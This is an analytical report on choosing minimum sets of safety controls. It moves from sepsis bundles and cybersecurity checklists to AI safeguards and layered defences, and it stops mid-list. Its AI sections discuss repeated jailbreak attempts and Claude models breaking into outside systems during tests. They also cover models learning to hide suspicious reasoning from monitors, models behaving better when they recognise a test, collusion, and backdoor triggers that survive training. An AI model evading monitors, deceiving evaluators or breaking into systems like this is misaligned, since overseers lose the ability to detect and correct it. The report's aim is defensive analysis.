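Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best case for judging a minimum set because researchers compared a longer list of practices with a shorter one. In 2001, a trial of 263 patients at a Detroit hospital tested a six-hour protocol called early goal-directed therapy. Doctors inserted a special central line to measure pressure and oxygen in the blood, and used fluids, drugs and transfusions to keep the readings at set targets. In the hospital, 30.5% of patients treated with the protocol died, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care. The international sepsis guidelines, written by experts, then included the targets in their care bundles, which are short lists of practices that doctors carry out together for every eligible patient.

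Three large randomised trials later compared the protocol with usual care, which by then normally included early antibiotics and fluids.

| Trial | Country | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS (2014) | United States | 1,341 | 21.0% at 60 days | 18.9% at 60 days |
| ARISE (2014) | Mainly Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% at 90 days | 18.8% at 90 days |
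| ProMISe (2015) | England | 1,260 | 29.5% at 90 days | 29.2% at 90 days |

None of the differences was significant. ProCESS also had a third group, whose doctors followed a simpler protocol without the special central line, and 18.2% of those patients died. In effect, the trials removed the most elaborate items from the bundle and found no loss of protection. The results don't rule out a small benefit from those items, but they make a large one very unlikely.

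The protocol may still have helped the patients in the Detroit trial. That trial's comparison group died at a much higher rate than any group in the later trials, perhaps because doctors in 2001 treated sepsis more slowly. If the protocol saved lives mainly by making doctors act quickly, the special line and the targets would have become unnecessary once doctors acted quickly without it.

Seymour and colleagues (2017) then studied the simpler items that remained, using records of 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State, which had required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols. Staff were supposed to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and give antibiotics within three hours. Each extra hour taken to finish this bundle was associated with 4% higher odds of death. The increase was also 4% for each hour's delay in antibiotics alone, but only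 1% for the first large dose of fluids, which could be chance.

Antibiotics therefore seem to account for much of the benefit of speed. But the comparison was not randomised, and doctors may give fluids fastest to the patients who look sickest, which would hide a benefit from giving them early. The evidence is strong enough to justify keeping antibiotics on a minimum list, but not to justify removing fluids.

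The experts who put the targets in the bundle had evidence from a randomised trial, which is stronger support than almost any AI safety control has. It took another 13 years and thousands of patients to find out that the targets could be removed.

### Counting attack techniques

Cybersecurity also has official short lists, and more direct comparisons between short and full lists, but most of these comparisons are theoretical. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes 18 controls made up of 153 specific safeguards. A small firm can begin with the 56 safeguards in the first "implementation group", which CIS calls essential cyber hygiene.

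To estimate the lists' effect, CIS (2021) used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that hackers have used in real attacks. It chose five common types of attack from an annual report on data breaches, listed the techniques used in each, and identified which of them its safeguards could mitigate or detect. This measures coverage, the share of known routes to harm that at least one control acts on.

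The first group covers between 77% and 86% of the techniques, depending on the type of attack. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* gives 78% for the first group and 91% for the full list, while GovTech's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades* gives 92% for the full list. The first group therefore provides about 85% of the full list's ransomware coverage with a little over a third of the safeguards. It leaves 22% of ransomware techniques uncovered, compared with about 9% for the full list.

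Coverage is a poor measure of how many attacks will fail. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the short list covers 78% of the techniques for each step. If the attacker chose techniques at random, the list would cover at least one of the five in 99.95% of attacks. But human attackers, unlike infections, can study the list, and one who finds an uncovered technique for every step will meet no safeguard. The true share of attacks that meet a safeguard lies somewhere between these extremes, and counting techniques isn't enough to determine it.

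The count also gives rare and very common techniques equal weight, and it is accurate only if companies carry out every safeguard properly. It leaves out the value of safeguards that don't block any technique directly. Someone who shortened the list purely by coverage might first cut the inventory of computers, because ATT&CK may not list it as a defence, even though a firm can't update a machine it has forgotten about.

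CIS also found that one safeguard, a process for keeping systems securely configured, was a "linchpin" against all five types of attack. That is a good reason to put it on any short list, but it also means that a mistake in that one process would weaken a firm's defences against all five.

All these figures come from CIS, which wrote the list and has an interest in its short list looking good. CIS published its method, which helps, but it also decided which safeguards count as acting on which techniques.

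### Cyber Essentials on paper and in real breaches

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is shorter still, with five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. They are meant to stop common attacks that need little skill. The government developed the scheme with a standards body and two security organisations, launched it in 2014, and requires it for some public contracts.

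Such, Ciholas and colleagues, most of them from Lancaster University, carried out the first evaluation, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*. They drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 that had become public over two years. They reviewed the systems of four small and medium-sized firms and found that 137 of the vulnerabilities affected at least one firm. In their judgement, the five controls would fully deal with 95 of these (69%), partly deal with 40 (29%) and do nothing about two.

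The researchers examined each firm's systems, without attacking them, and worked out what would happen if the firm followed the scheme almost perfectly. For most of the partly covered vulnerabilities, protection depended on a supplier releasing a fix, so the firm would have been exposed until then. The study left out phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into opening a file or giving away a password. The UK government paid for the research.

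Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, object that a random sample of vulnerabilities is a bad guide to real attacks, because criminals choose the vulnerabilities that offer the most gain for the least effort and only about 5% are ever exploited. The true protection could therefore be lower or higher than 69%. If criminals mostly use old vulnerabilities with known fixes, prompt updates would stop more attacks than the sample suggests. Woods and Seymour expect the true protection to be lower than the study's headline figure of 98.5%, which counts partly as well as fully covered vulnerabilities, and they are very likely right.

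In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used reports of real breaches from a security company. Of the 50 breaches, 45 had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an incident back through the events that caused it, and marked the points where a control could have interrupted those events.

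In an analysis of the whole first phase of each attack, the five controls would have been enough in 17 of the 45 cases. In an analysis of only the earliest events in that phase, they would have been enough in 25. Both figures are far below what the vulnerability study suggests, although the two studies, which share an author, measure different things.

The table shows how many of the 45 breaches each control was relevant to.

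| Cyber Essentials control | Breaches | Control outside the scheme | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 39 | Logging and monitoring | 26 |
| Secure configuration | 39 | Staff education | 23 |
| Protection against malicious software | 25 | Security policies | 20 |
| Control over access | 22 | Encryption | 9 |
| Security updates | 19 | Backups | 9 |

Logging and monitoring, which the scheme leaves out, was relevant more often than three of the five controls it includes. In the earlier study, by contrast, security updates had been the most useful control. This is partly because that study started from software flaws, so it was bound to find that fixing them is important. A study that starts from breaches also covers those that began when an employee clicked on a malicious link.

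Backups let a firm recover its files without paying a ransom, though they don't keep an attacker out. Badva and colleagues question whether a minimum set should contain only preventive controls, because that assumes its writers can foresee every attack.

The researchers' numbers could overstate or understate how much the five controls protect. It is easy to say what would have stopped an attack once you know how it unfolded, and an attacker who met a firewall might have found another way in. But the researchers saw only successful attacks, so the 45 could not include any that the controls had already stopped at other firms.

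### Surveys and insurance claims

In 2023, the government department that helps to run Cyber Essentials hired a consultancy to measure its impact. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) is based mainly on surveys of 606 organisations that had held the certificate and 516 that never had. The consultants decided not to measure attacks because these can be infrequent and victims may not report them. They also considered following organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but chose a quicker comparison between users and non-users.

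Of the scheme's users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never joined were similarly confident about their own security, which the consultants put down to overconfidence. The users may have been overconfident too. Only 8% of them had noticed fewer incidents among suppliers since using the scheme to manage that risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

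The evaluation also overstates the Lancaster research. It describes the controls as stopping "up to 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities", but that figure includes vulnerabilities the controls only partly deal with, and it comes from a paper exercise.

Insurance claims are the closest thing to an observed effect. The evaluation cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC, the government's cyber security centre, later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister cited the 92% figure to argue that the government could now "prove" that the scheme works.

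It doesn't prove that, because firms that seek a certificate probably take security more seriously to begin with. When users were asked how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. They may be overstating this, but 76% also said that they had taken security measures beyond the five. A comparison that doesn't adjust for revenue could also be badly wrong, because one study in Woods and Seymour's review found that revenue was the best predictor of whether a firm would claim. Firms that received their insurance free with a certificate may also be less likely to remember that they have it, and so less likely to claim.

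The change from 80% to 92% is a reason for caution. If uncertified firms make 100 claims, the same number of certified firms make 20 on the earlier figure and 8 on the later one. That difference is more likely to come from a small number of claims, or a change in which firms were compared, than from the security scheme improving so much so quickly.

Still, an 80% gap is large enough that the controls probably explain some of it. If they had no effect, other differences between the firms would have to make uncertified firms five times as likely to claim. The insurer could give a much better estimate of the controls' effect by publishing claim rates for firms of the same size and industry, before and after certification.

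Breaches at certified firms don't show whether the scheme works either. *Mind the security gap* notes that several well-known British organisations were certified when they were breached. But with more than 31,000 certified organisations, some would suffer a breach even if the scheme prevented most attacks.

### Australia's Essential Eight

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, chose its Essential Eight from a list of 37 strategies. The eight strategies are to update applications, update operating systems, require more than a password to log in, limit administrators' powers, allow only approved programs to run, restrict macros (small programs inside Office documents), remove risky features from applications, and keep regular backups.

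The Australian and British lists overlap on updates, access and configuration, but only Australia's includes backups and only Britain's includes firewalls. Both agencies had plenty of expertise and were trying to stop many of the same attackers, so this is another sign that two capable groups can choose different minimum sets.

ASD grades each strategy on four maturity levels, from 0 to 3. Since July 2022, most central government bodies in Australia have had to reach at least Level 2 on all eight strategies. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that only 22% of the bodies surveyed had done so, including some for which the requirement is only a recommendation. For each of seven strategies, at least 46% had reached Level 2, but a body's overall level is that of its weakest strategy.

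The share fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 because ASD had made the requirements stricter in November 2023. For example, some bodies had been counting security questions as a second proof of identity, but the new version required methods that could resist phishing. Security may well have improved that year even though the share fell.

These figures measure adoption, and ASD would struggle to link them to breaches. Only 35% of government bodies said they reported at least half of the incidents they saw to ASD. A body with good monitoring might also detect and report more attacks than a careless one, and so look less secure.

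### Having a control and using it well

Some researchers have compared organisations to see which controls go with fewer incidents. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They found that reducing the number of systems attackers can reach was the most effective measure, followed by installing updates quickly. In one study by Marsh, an insurance broker, organisations that "hardened" their systems by removing unnecessary features were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure for the next-best control was 2.92.

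Findings on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, are harder to reconcile. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations it was the least effective of eleven controls. Both could be right, because a company that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, and an attacker will look for the other ten. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers.

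Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation uses a control matters more than whether it has it, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first claim fits the evidence, including the surgical evidence from the Netherlands. The claim about laws goes beyond the evidence, because none of the results they describe come from a requirement where someone checked compliance. A law requiring phishing-resistant login on every account, with inspectors to test it, would differ from one requiring a company only to state whether it uses multi-factor authentication. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, a cyber insurer that sells an alternative to regulation and produced some of the evidence.

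Careful organisations also tend to adopt many good practices together, as the American hospitals that reliably gave aspirin did. In one study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A login check can't help recover encrypted files, so having one was probably a sign of better security in general. Among shared web hosts, the number of sites and addresses they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3%.

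### When short lists kept their value

Short lists worked best when each item acted directly on a known cause of harm and already had its own evidence. Antibiotics kill the bacteria that cause sepsis, and chlorhexidine kills bacteria on the skin around a central line. The targets that were dropped from sepsis care were less direct. They required doctors to keep a reading within a range, on the assumption that survival would follow. By this standard, an AI company's filter for dangerous answers is a better candidate for a minimum set than a score on a general safety benchmark, provided someone has shown that the filter works.

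Somebody other than the person doing the work also has to be able to see whether it was done. Michigan's nurses could stop a procedure, while Ontario's hospitals reported on themselves. Fewer than a third of organisations certified under Cyber Essentials have its higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, in which an independent assessor tests a sample of their systems. The rest are certified on their own answers, which their board signs off and a certifier reviews.

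A minimum set of controls helps most where existing practice is poor. The largest AI developers already do much of what a panel would probably require, so a minimum set might change little for them, as in the English hospitals. It could do far more for a small company that has never tested its chatbot. One large firm told Pye Tait that through Cyber Essentials it had found 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life. Another study in Woods and Seymour's review found that organisations running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make an insurance claim.

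The successful lists were also narrow in scope. The central-line bundle prevents one kind of infection. Cyber Essentials is for common, low-skill attacks, and the government tells organisations that face more advanced ones to do more. If a list were meant to make an AI system "safe" in general, nobody could say which failures counted against it. A list for one class of deployer and one kind of harm, such as a public chatbot giving instructions for a weapon, would be much easier to test.

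Finally, short lists need somebody to keep revising them. ASD used its own investigations of attacks to tighten the Essential Eight, even though this made the government's compliance figures look worse. The sepsis bundle improved only after researchers treated thousands of patients without some of its items. No hospital could have learned from its own compliance records that those items were unnecessary.

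## How AI safety controls protect, singly and together

A minimum set could leave out a control that works well if another control in the set already stops the same attacks. Anyone shortening a list of controls therefore needs to know how often each one works on its own and how much protection the list would lose without it.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they rated highly. In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model and trains it to refuse the requests that got through.

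Attackers who get ten attempts at a prompt injection succeed 50% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt if each attempt has the same independent chance. A model that resists 93% of single attacks would look strong in a test that tried each attack once, yet an attacker with ten attempts would beat it half the time. A minimum set that requires resistance to attack therefore has to specify both the pass mark and the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate has been falling slightly, but they also cite a project in which members of the public found more than 60,000 successful attacks, far too many for a developer to address one by one.

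Further training can also undo refusal training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to offer malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A small firm that adapts a bought-in model for its own product might do similar damage without noticing, which is a good reason to test a model again after adapting it. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the original developer can't stop them. For such models, removing dangerous material from the training data seems to give more lasting protection than refusal training. It also seems to work better against complex tasks, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

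### Input and output classifiers

Bengio and colleagues conclude that tools that check a model's inputs and outputs can prevent many harms. The number they prevent depends on who is attacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. A classifier could therefore pass a company's internal tests but fail AISI's.

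False alarms are a bigger problem than their rate suggests, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 133 million exchanges, 100 of them dangerous. If its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it will catch 95 dangerous exchanges and block about 133,000 harmless ones. That is about 1,400 harmless exchanges blocked for every dangerous one caught, and many of the people wrongly blocked will be biologists doing their jobs.

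The figure of 133 million comes from a real case. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could have spotted a dangerous conversation at the time.

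When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people assigned to attack the model. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Monitoring

Companies commonly monitor an AI agent with a second AI system, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. This depends on the reasoning text being informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Developers can cause some of this weakening by rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because the model may learn to leave out the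 suspicious parts and still behave just as badly.

How much a search finds also depends on where people look. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple first scan to pick out 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

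People would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each, so a company can hardly do such a search without AI. Human attention is also scarce in routine monitoring. According to a security blog's reading of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about 50 records of agents' work a week reach manual review, and the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents. The wide search was thorough, but it took place months after the break-ins. Monitoring that finds an incident so late can't stop it but can help prevent later ones.

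Anthropic argues that a model planning serious harm would have to think about it many times and so would probably get caught at least once. If the chances of detection are independent, a monitor that detects only 10% of suspicious steps would catch at least one of 50 such steps 99.5% of the time. But if the monitor cannot detect that kind of step, it will miss all 50. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the argument because the dangerous behaviour may not look very different from the lesser misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate.

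### Identity checks, staged access and weight security

The case for these three controls rests more on reasoning and expert opinion than on catch rates. An identity check can make other controls much more effective by limiting the number of attempts, although it doesn't block any answers itself. The attacker with a 6.7% chance per attempt could raise his chance of success to 50% by trying repeatedly. If the company detects his first failure, closes his account and can recognise him when he tries to open another, his chance stays at 6.7%.

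That only works if the checks are good. Outside vendors vetted the 50,000 contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors' checks would not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. Researchers have also proposed giving AI agents digital identities so that investigators can tell whose agent caused harm, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say whether these will work.

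Access limits, which experts rated highly in the 2023 survey, can fail. In spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was available to them without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes. However, the route had already been open for several weeks, so requiring a quick response would have done little without a way to detect the problem.

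Nobody took model weights in that incident, but that is little evidence of how secure they were against someone trying to steal them. The best argument for protecting weights is that a thief who runs the model on their own computers faces no output classifier, no monitor and no identity check. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies were doing less to fulfil their voluntary commitments on weight security than any of the others it examined.

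### Low risk without strong safeguards

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as low for its models as of mid-July. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and only secondarily to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

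The review was "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had seen much more earlier in the year, in a pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

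Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar order of confidence. According to its contents list, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, but if they have a pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz doubts even that, because he thinks a company is unlikely to have guarded against something it failed to detect. He also notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false.

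AI models' limited ability may not keep the risk low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much fuller access, also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. A company with the same controls in 2027 as in 2026, and a record that is still clean, could therefore be much less safe.

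A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a control works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 1% without the control, and 0.1% with it if it works. A year without a catastrophe is then 99% likely if the control is useless and 99.9% likely if it works. Someone who was 50% sure beforehand that the control worked should be 50.2% sure after such a year. Ten such years would raise this only to about 52%.

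The same goes for the contractors. By a standard statistical rule, when none of *n* people does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 50,000 people that is 6 in 100,000. Among 100 million members of the public, the same rate would mean 6,000 people seeking help with a biological weapon. Even this assumes that the review missed nobody and that paid contractors resemble the public. Anthropic sensibly concluded from the gap that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

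### Adding layers together

If each layer of safeguards misses 10% of dangerous cases and the misses are independent, two layers together miss 1% of those cases (0.1 × 0.1) and three miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Common-cause failure, in which several controls fail at once for one shared reason, changes these numbers a great deal. Imagine 10,000 dangerous cases, of which each layer misses 1,000. Suppose that a fifth of those misses, 200 cases, have a shared cause, so that every layer misses the same 200. The other 800 are independent. Let *q* be the share of cases that each layer misses, *b* the part of those misses with a shared cause, and *n* the number of layers. The share that gets past every layer is then approximately

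*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 however many layers there are. The second term is 0.08² = 0.0064 for two layers and 0.08³ = 0.0005 for three. Two layers therefore miss about 2.6% of cases and three miss about 2.1%.

| Part of misses with a shared cause | Two layers miss | Three layers miss | Any number of layers misses at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
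| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the 20% row, dropping the third layer lets through about 30% more cases, whereas with independent layers it would let through ten times as many. But even with all three layers in place, about 20 times as many cases get through as would if the layers were independent. A company that looked only at how little protection it lost by dropping a layer might think its shorter list was efficient, when it should worry about how weak the full list was.

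The percentage of protection kept does not show this difference, because two layers keep over 99% of the protection of three whether the layers are independent or share a fifth of their misses. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the cases that get through matter more than the percentage stopped.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on which layer it is. Suppose layers A, B and C each miss 10% of cases. A fifth of A's and B's misses come from a cause they share, while C works on a different principle and misses cases independently. All three together miss about 0.26% of cases. Removing B raises this to 1%, and removing C raises it to 2.6%. But a panel that rated the layers one at a time would have no reason to prefer C, because all three have the same miss rate on their own.

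In recent incidents, controls have failed from shared causes. One wrong setting turned off both the blocking and the logging on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models were running without the security safeguards that protect released versions, as is standard in such tests. The testers had also told Claude that it was in a simulation, which probably made it less cautious. Isolation from the internet had made it reasonable to relax the other controls, so when that isolation failed, little protection remained.

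Using one AI system to monitor another creates a subtler dependence. If the same developer trained both on much the same data, the monitor may accept the reasoning that misled the agent. Theft of the model weights is the most complete common cause of failure, because it removes every deployment safeguard at once.

Even the figures for independent layers assume that dangerous cases arrive more or less at random, but Bengio and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers can design an attack to break each layer in turn. Repeated attempts also help attackers. If attempts are unrelated, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting past three independent layers at least once, but an 87% chance if a fifth of the layers' misses have a shared cause.

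### Weaknesses that alignment methods share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked to what extent different methods of making models behave well would fail under the same conditions. In their example of the two extremes, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

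They then compared seven methods against seven general conditions that might defeat them. Five of the methods appear below. In AI feedback, a second AI system, instead of people, rates answers. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the developer rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to something like dishonesty.

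| Could this condition defeat the method? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high abilities, or a sudden jump in them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow extra training causes broad bad behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
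| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

The three feedback methods share five weaknesses. Adding AI feedback to human feedback doesn't protect against any of the conditions that human feedback leaves open. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, which is that training may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although they know of no highly capable general model that developers have trained with debate. The two methods not shown here avoid many of the weaknesses, but they require sacrifices that companies in a race are unlikely to make.

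These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the condition might defeat the method, so two methods with identical columns could still fail in different cases. However, the researchers cite some experimental evidence that different methods can fail in the same case. In work by Hubinger and colleagues, human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

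A company that uses both human and AI feedback should probably count them as one layer of protection. Dung and Mai left monitoring and safety evaluations out of their comparison, but they consider both promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques compared. But tests also share a weakness. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that a model's awareness of being tested may weaken the results of alignment tests. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, all the tests it recognises will overstate how well it behaves.

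### Taking one control out

In a removal test, evaluators take one control out and measure how much protection is lost, as the sepsis trials did for a care bundle. These tests can be far quicker for software controls, and no member of the public needs to use the weakened system. Evaluators can run the same 1,000 test attacks against a system with every layer on, then with only the output classifier off, then with only the monitor off.

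The same attacks can reveal misses that share a cause. If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, about 10 would get past both if the layers failed independently. If 26 do, roughly a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause. This comparison requires evaluators to record what each layer would have done with every attack, including those that an earlier layer stopped.

Anthropic accidentally left its classifiers off for a group of contractors for eleven months. A proper test of the classifiers would also have needed a matched group of contractors with them on, a known number of dangerous requests, and working logs, and this episode had none of these. There may have been no real attacks in that period, so the result can't show whether the classifiers would have stopped every attack or none at all.

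Testing controls by removing them one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two classifiers are near-duplicates, each missing the same 10% of attacks. Removing either one makes no difference, so both look unnecessary, but removing both lets everything through. Someone cutting a list from thirty controls to eight therefore can't simply test each control once and discard the 22 that seemed to matter least. They also can't test every possible set of eight, because there are 5,852,925 of them. A workable compromise is to remove the least useful control, test the rest again, and repeat. Going from thirty to eight this way takes 429 tests. It won't always find the best eight, but it won't discard both duplicates by mistake.

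Companies seem to do too little of even the simpler checking. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which found that few systematically checked whether their practice matched their documented controls. Another study found that leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documentation.

Removal tests suit classifiers, monitors and refusal training, but not staff vetting and weight security, because it would be irresponsible to leave a valuable model unguarded to see whether someone steals it. Evaluators can instead hire testers to try to reach a harmless dummy file behind the same protections. This measures how hard the theft would be, but not how many people would attempt it.

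## A procedure for choosing and defending a minimum set

Choosing a minimum set of controls requires experiments, a panel of experts and some simple counting. Experiments can show that two filters catch the same attacks, which panel members will not notice if they rate controls one at a time. The panel is needed to judge whether stopping those attacks is worth the trouble to honest users. The procedure below uses each method for the questions it can settle. Separate teams have tried most of the steps, but nobody appears to have used them together.

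| Step | Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the class | Which deployments does the set bind? | The body that will issue the set |
| 2. List routes to harm and controls | What could go wrong, and what might prevent it? | Incident records, company policies, hired attackers, users |
| 3. Map controls to routes | Which control acts on which route? | Technical specialists, citing evidence |
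| 4. Rate the controls | How important is each one, and how burdensome? | The panel, under rules published beforehand |
| 5. Check coverage | Is any route open, or guarded by only one control? | Counting |
| 6. Run removal tests | Which controls duplicate each other? | Experiments |
| 7. Publish | Why these controls, and who disagreed? | The organisers |
| 8. Set triggers for revision | When does the set have to change? | Events named in advance |

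### What each step requires

Defining the class means stating the system's purpose, likely users, operating environment and boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as part of planning any risk assessment. "Companies with a chatbot" is too broad because a bank's assistant that can move money could cause harm in ways that a museum's guide cannot. A useful test is whether every deployment in the class could cause harm in the same ways.

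The organisers should list the routes before the controls, because people who start from controls tend to think only of the dangers those controls address. Company policies are a poor source of routes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Organisers could hire people to attack a typical system without telling them what to look for. Panellists should also be able to add routes as well as controls.

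The specialists should note whether each entry in the map rests on a test, a real incident or only an argument. Choosing controls by a simple count of routes would exclude audits and incident reports, so the specialists can instead record which other controls depend on those two.

The fourth step is the panel, and its rules have to be public before it votes. *Core Outcome Set-STAndardised Protocol Items* (Kirkham, Gorst and colleagues, 2019) lists 13 things that the plan for a core outcome set should contain, including the definition of consensus, the treatment of missing scores, the role of funders and any conflicts of interest. The advice was needed because only two of the 42 core sets for cancer in one review had a protocol.

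Panellists should score burden separately from importance, and the organisers should publish the burden scores by company size. Burden can then determine the choice between two controls that act on the same routes. It shouldn't reduce a control's importance score, because a burdensome control may be the only one that acts on a serious route.

The published plan should also include the rule for coverage. One possible rule is that if fewer than two controls in the set act on a serious route, organisers must add the highest-rated controls that do, whatever their scores. Without such a rule, organisers who add a control after the vote are overriding the panel, and critics will suspect them of adding a favourite. Some flexibility is still necessary. Kirkham and colleagues forgot to include an item in the second round of their survey, although several participants had suggested it. Participants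 at the final meeting voted to include it, and the team disclosed the mistake.

After the tests, the organisers publish a short entry for every candidate control, including those they rejected. Each entry should give the routes the control acts on, the evidence, each group's scores and the best objection in a dissenter's own words. A small company can then see why it has to pay for a control, and can challenge a specific claim.

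The six companies due to deliver minimum standards to the White House by the end of January 2027 probably don't have time to convene a panel. They could still complete the first three steps and publish the map, and outsiders would learn more from it than from a list of controls alone.

### An invented example

Suppose that the class consists of companies offering the public an AI assistant that can read web pages and send emails. Each company builds its assistant on somebody else's model. The class, the routes, the controls and all the figures here are invented. The organisers identify four routes to harm:

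1. A user tricks the assistant into giving dangerous instructions.
2. The assistant makes a harmful mistake without anyone attacking it.
3. An outsider hides instructions in a web page, and the assistant follows them.
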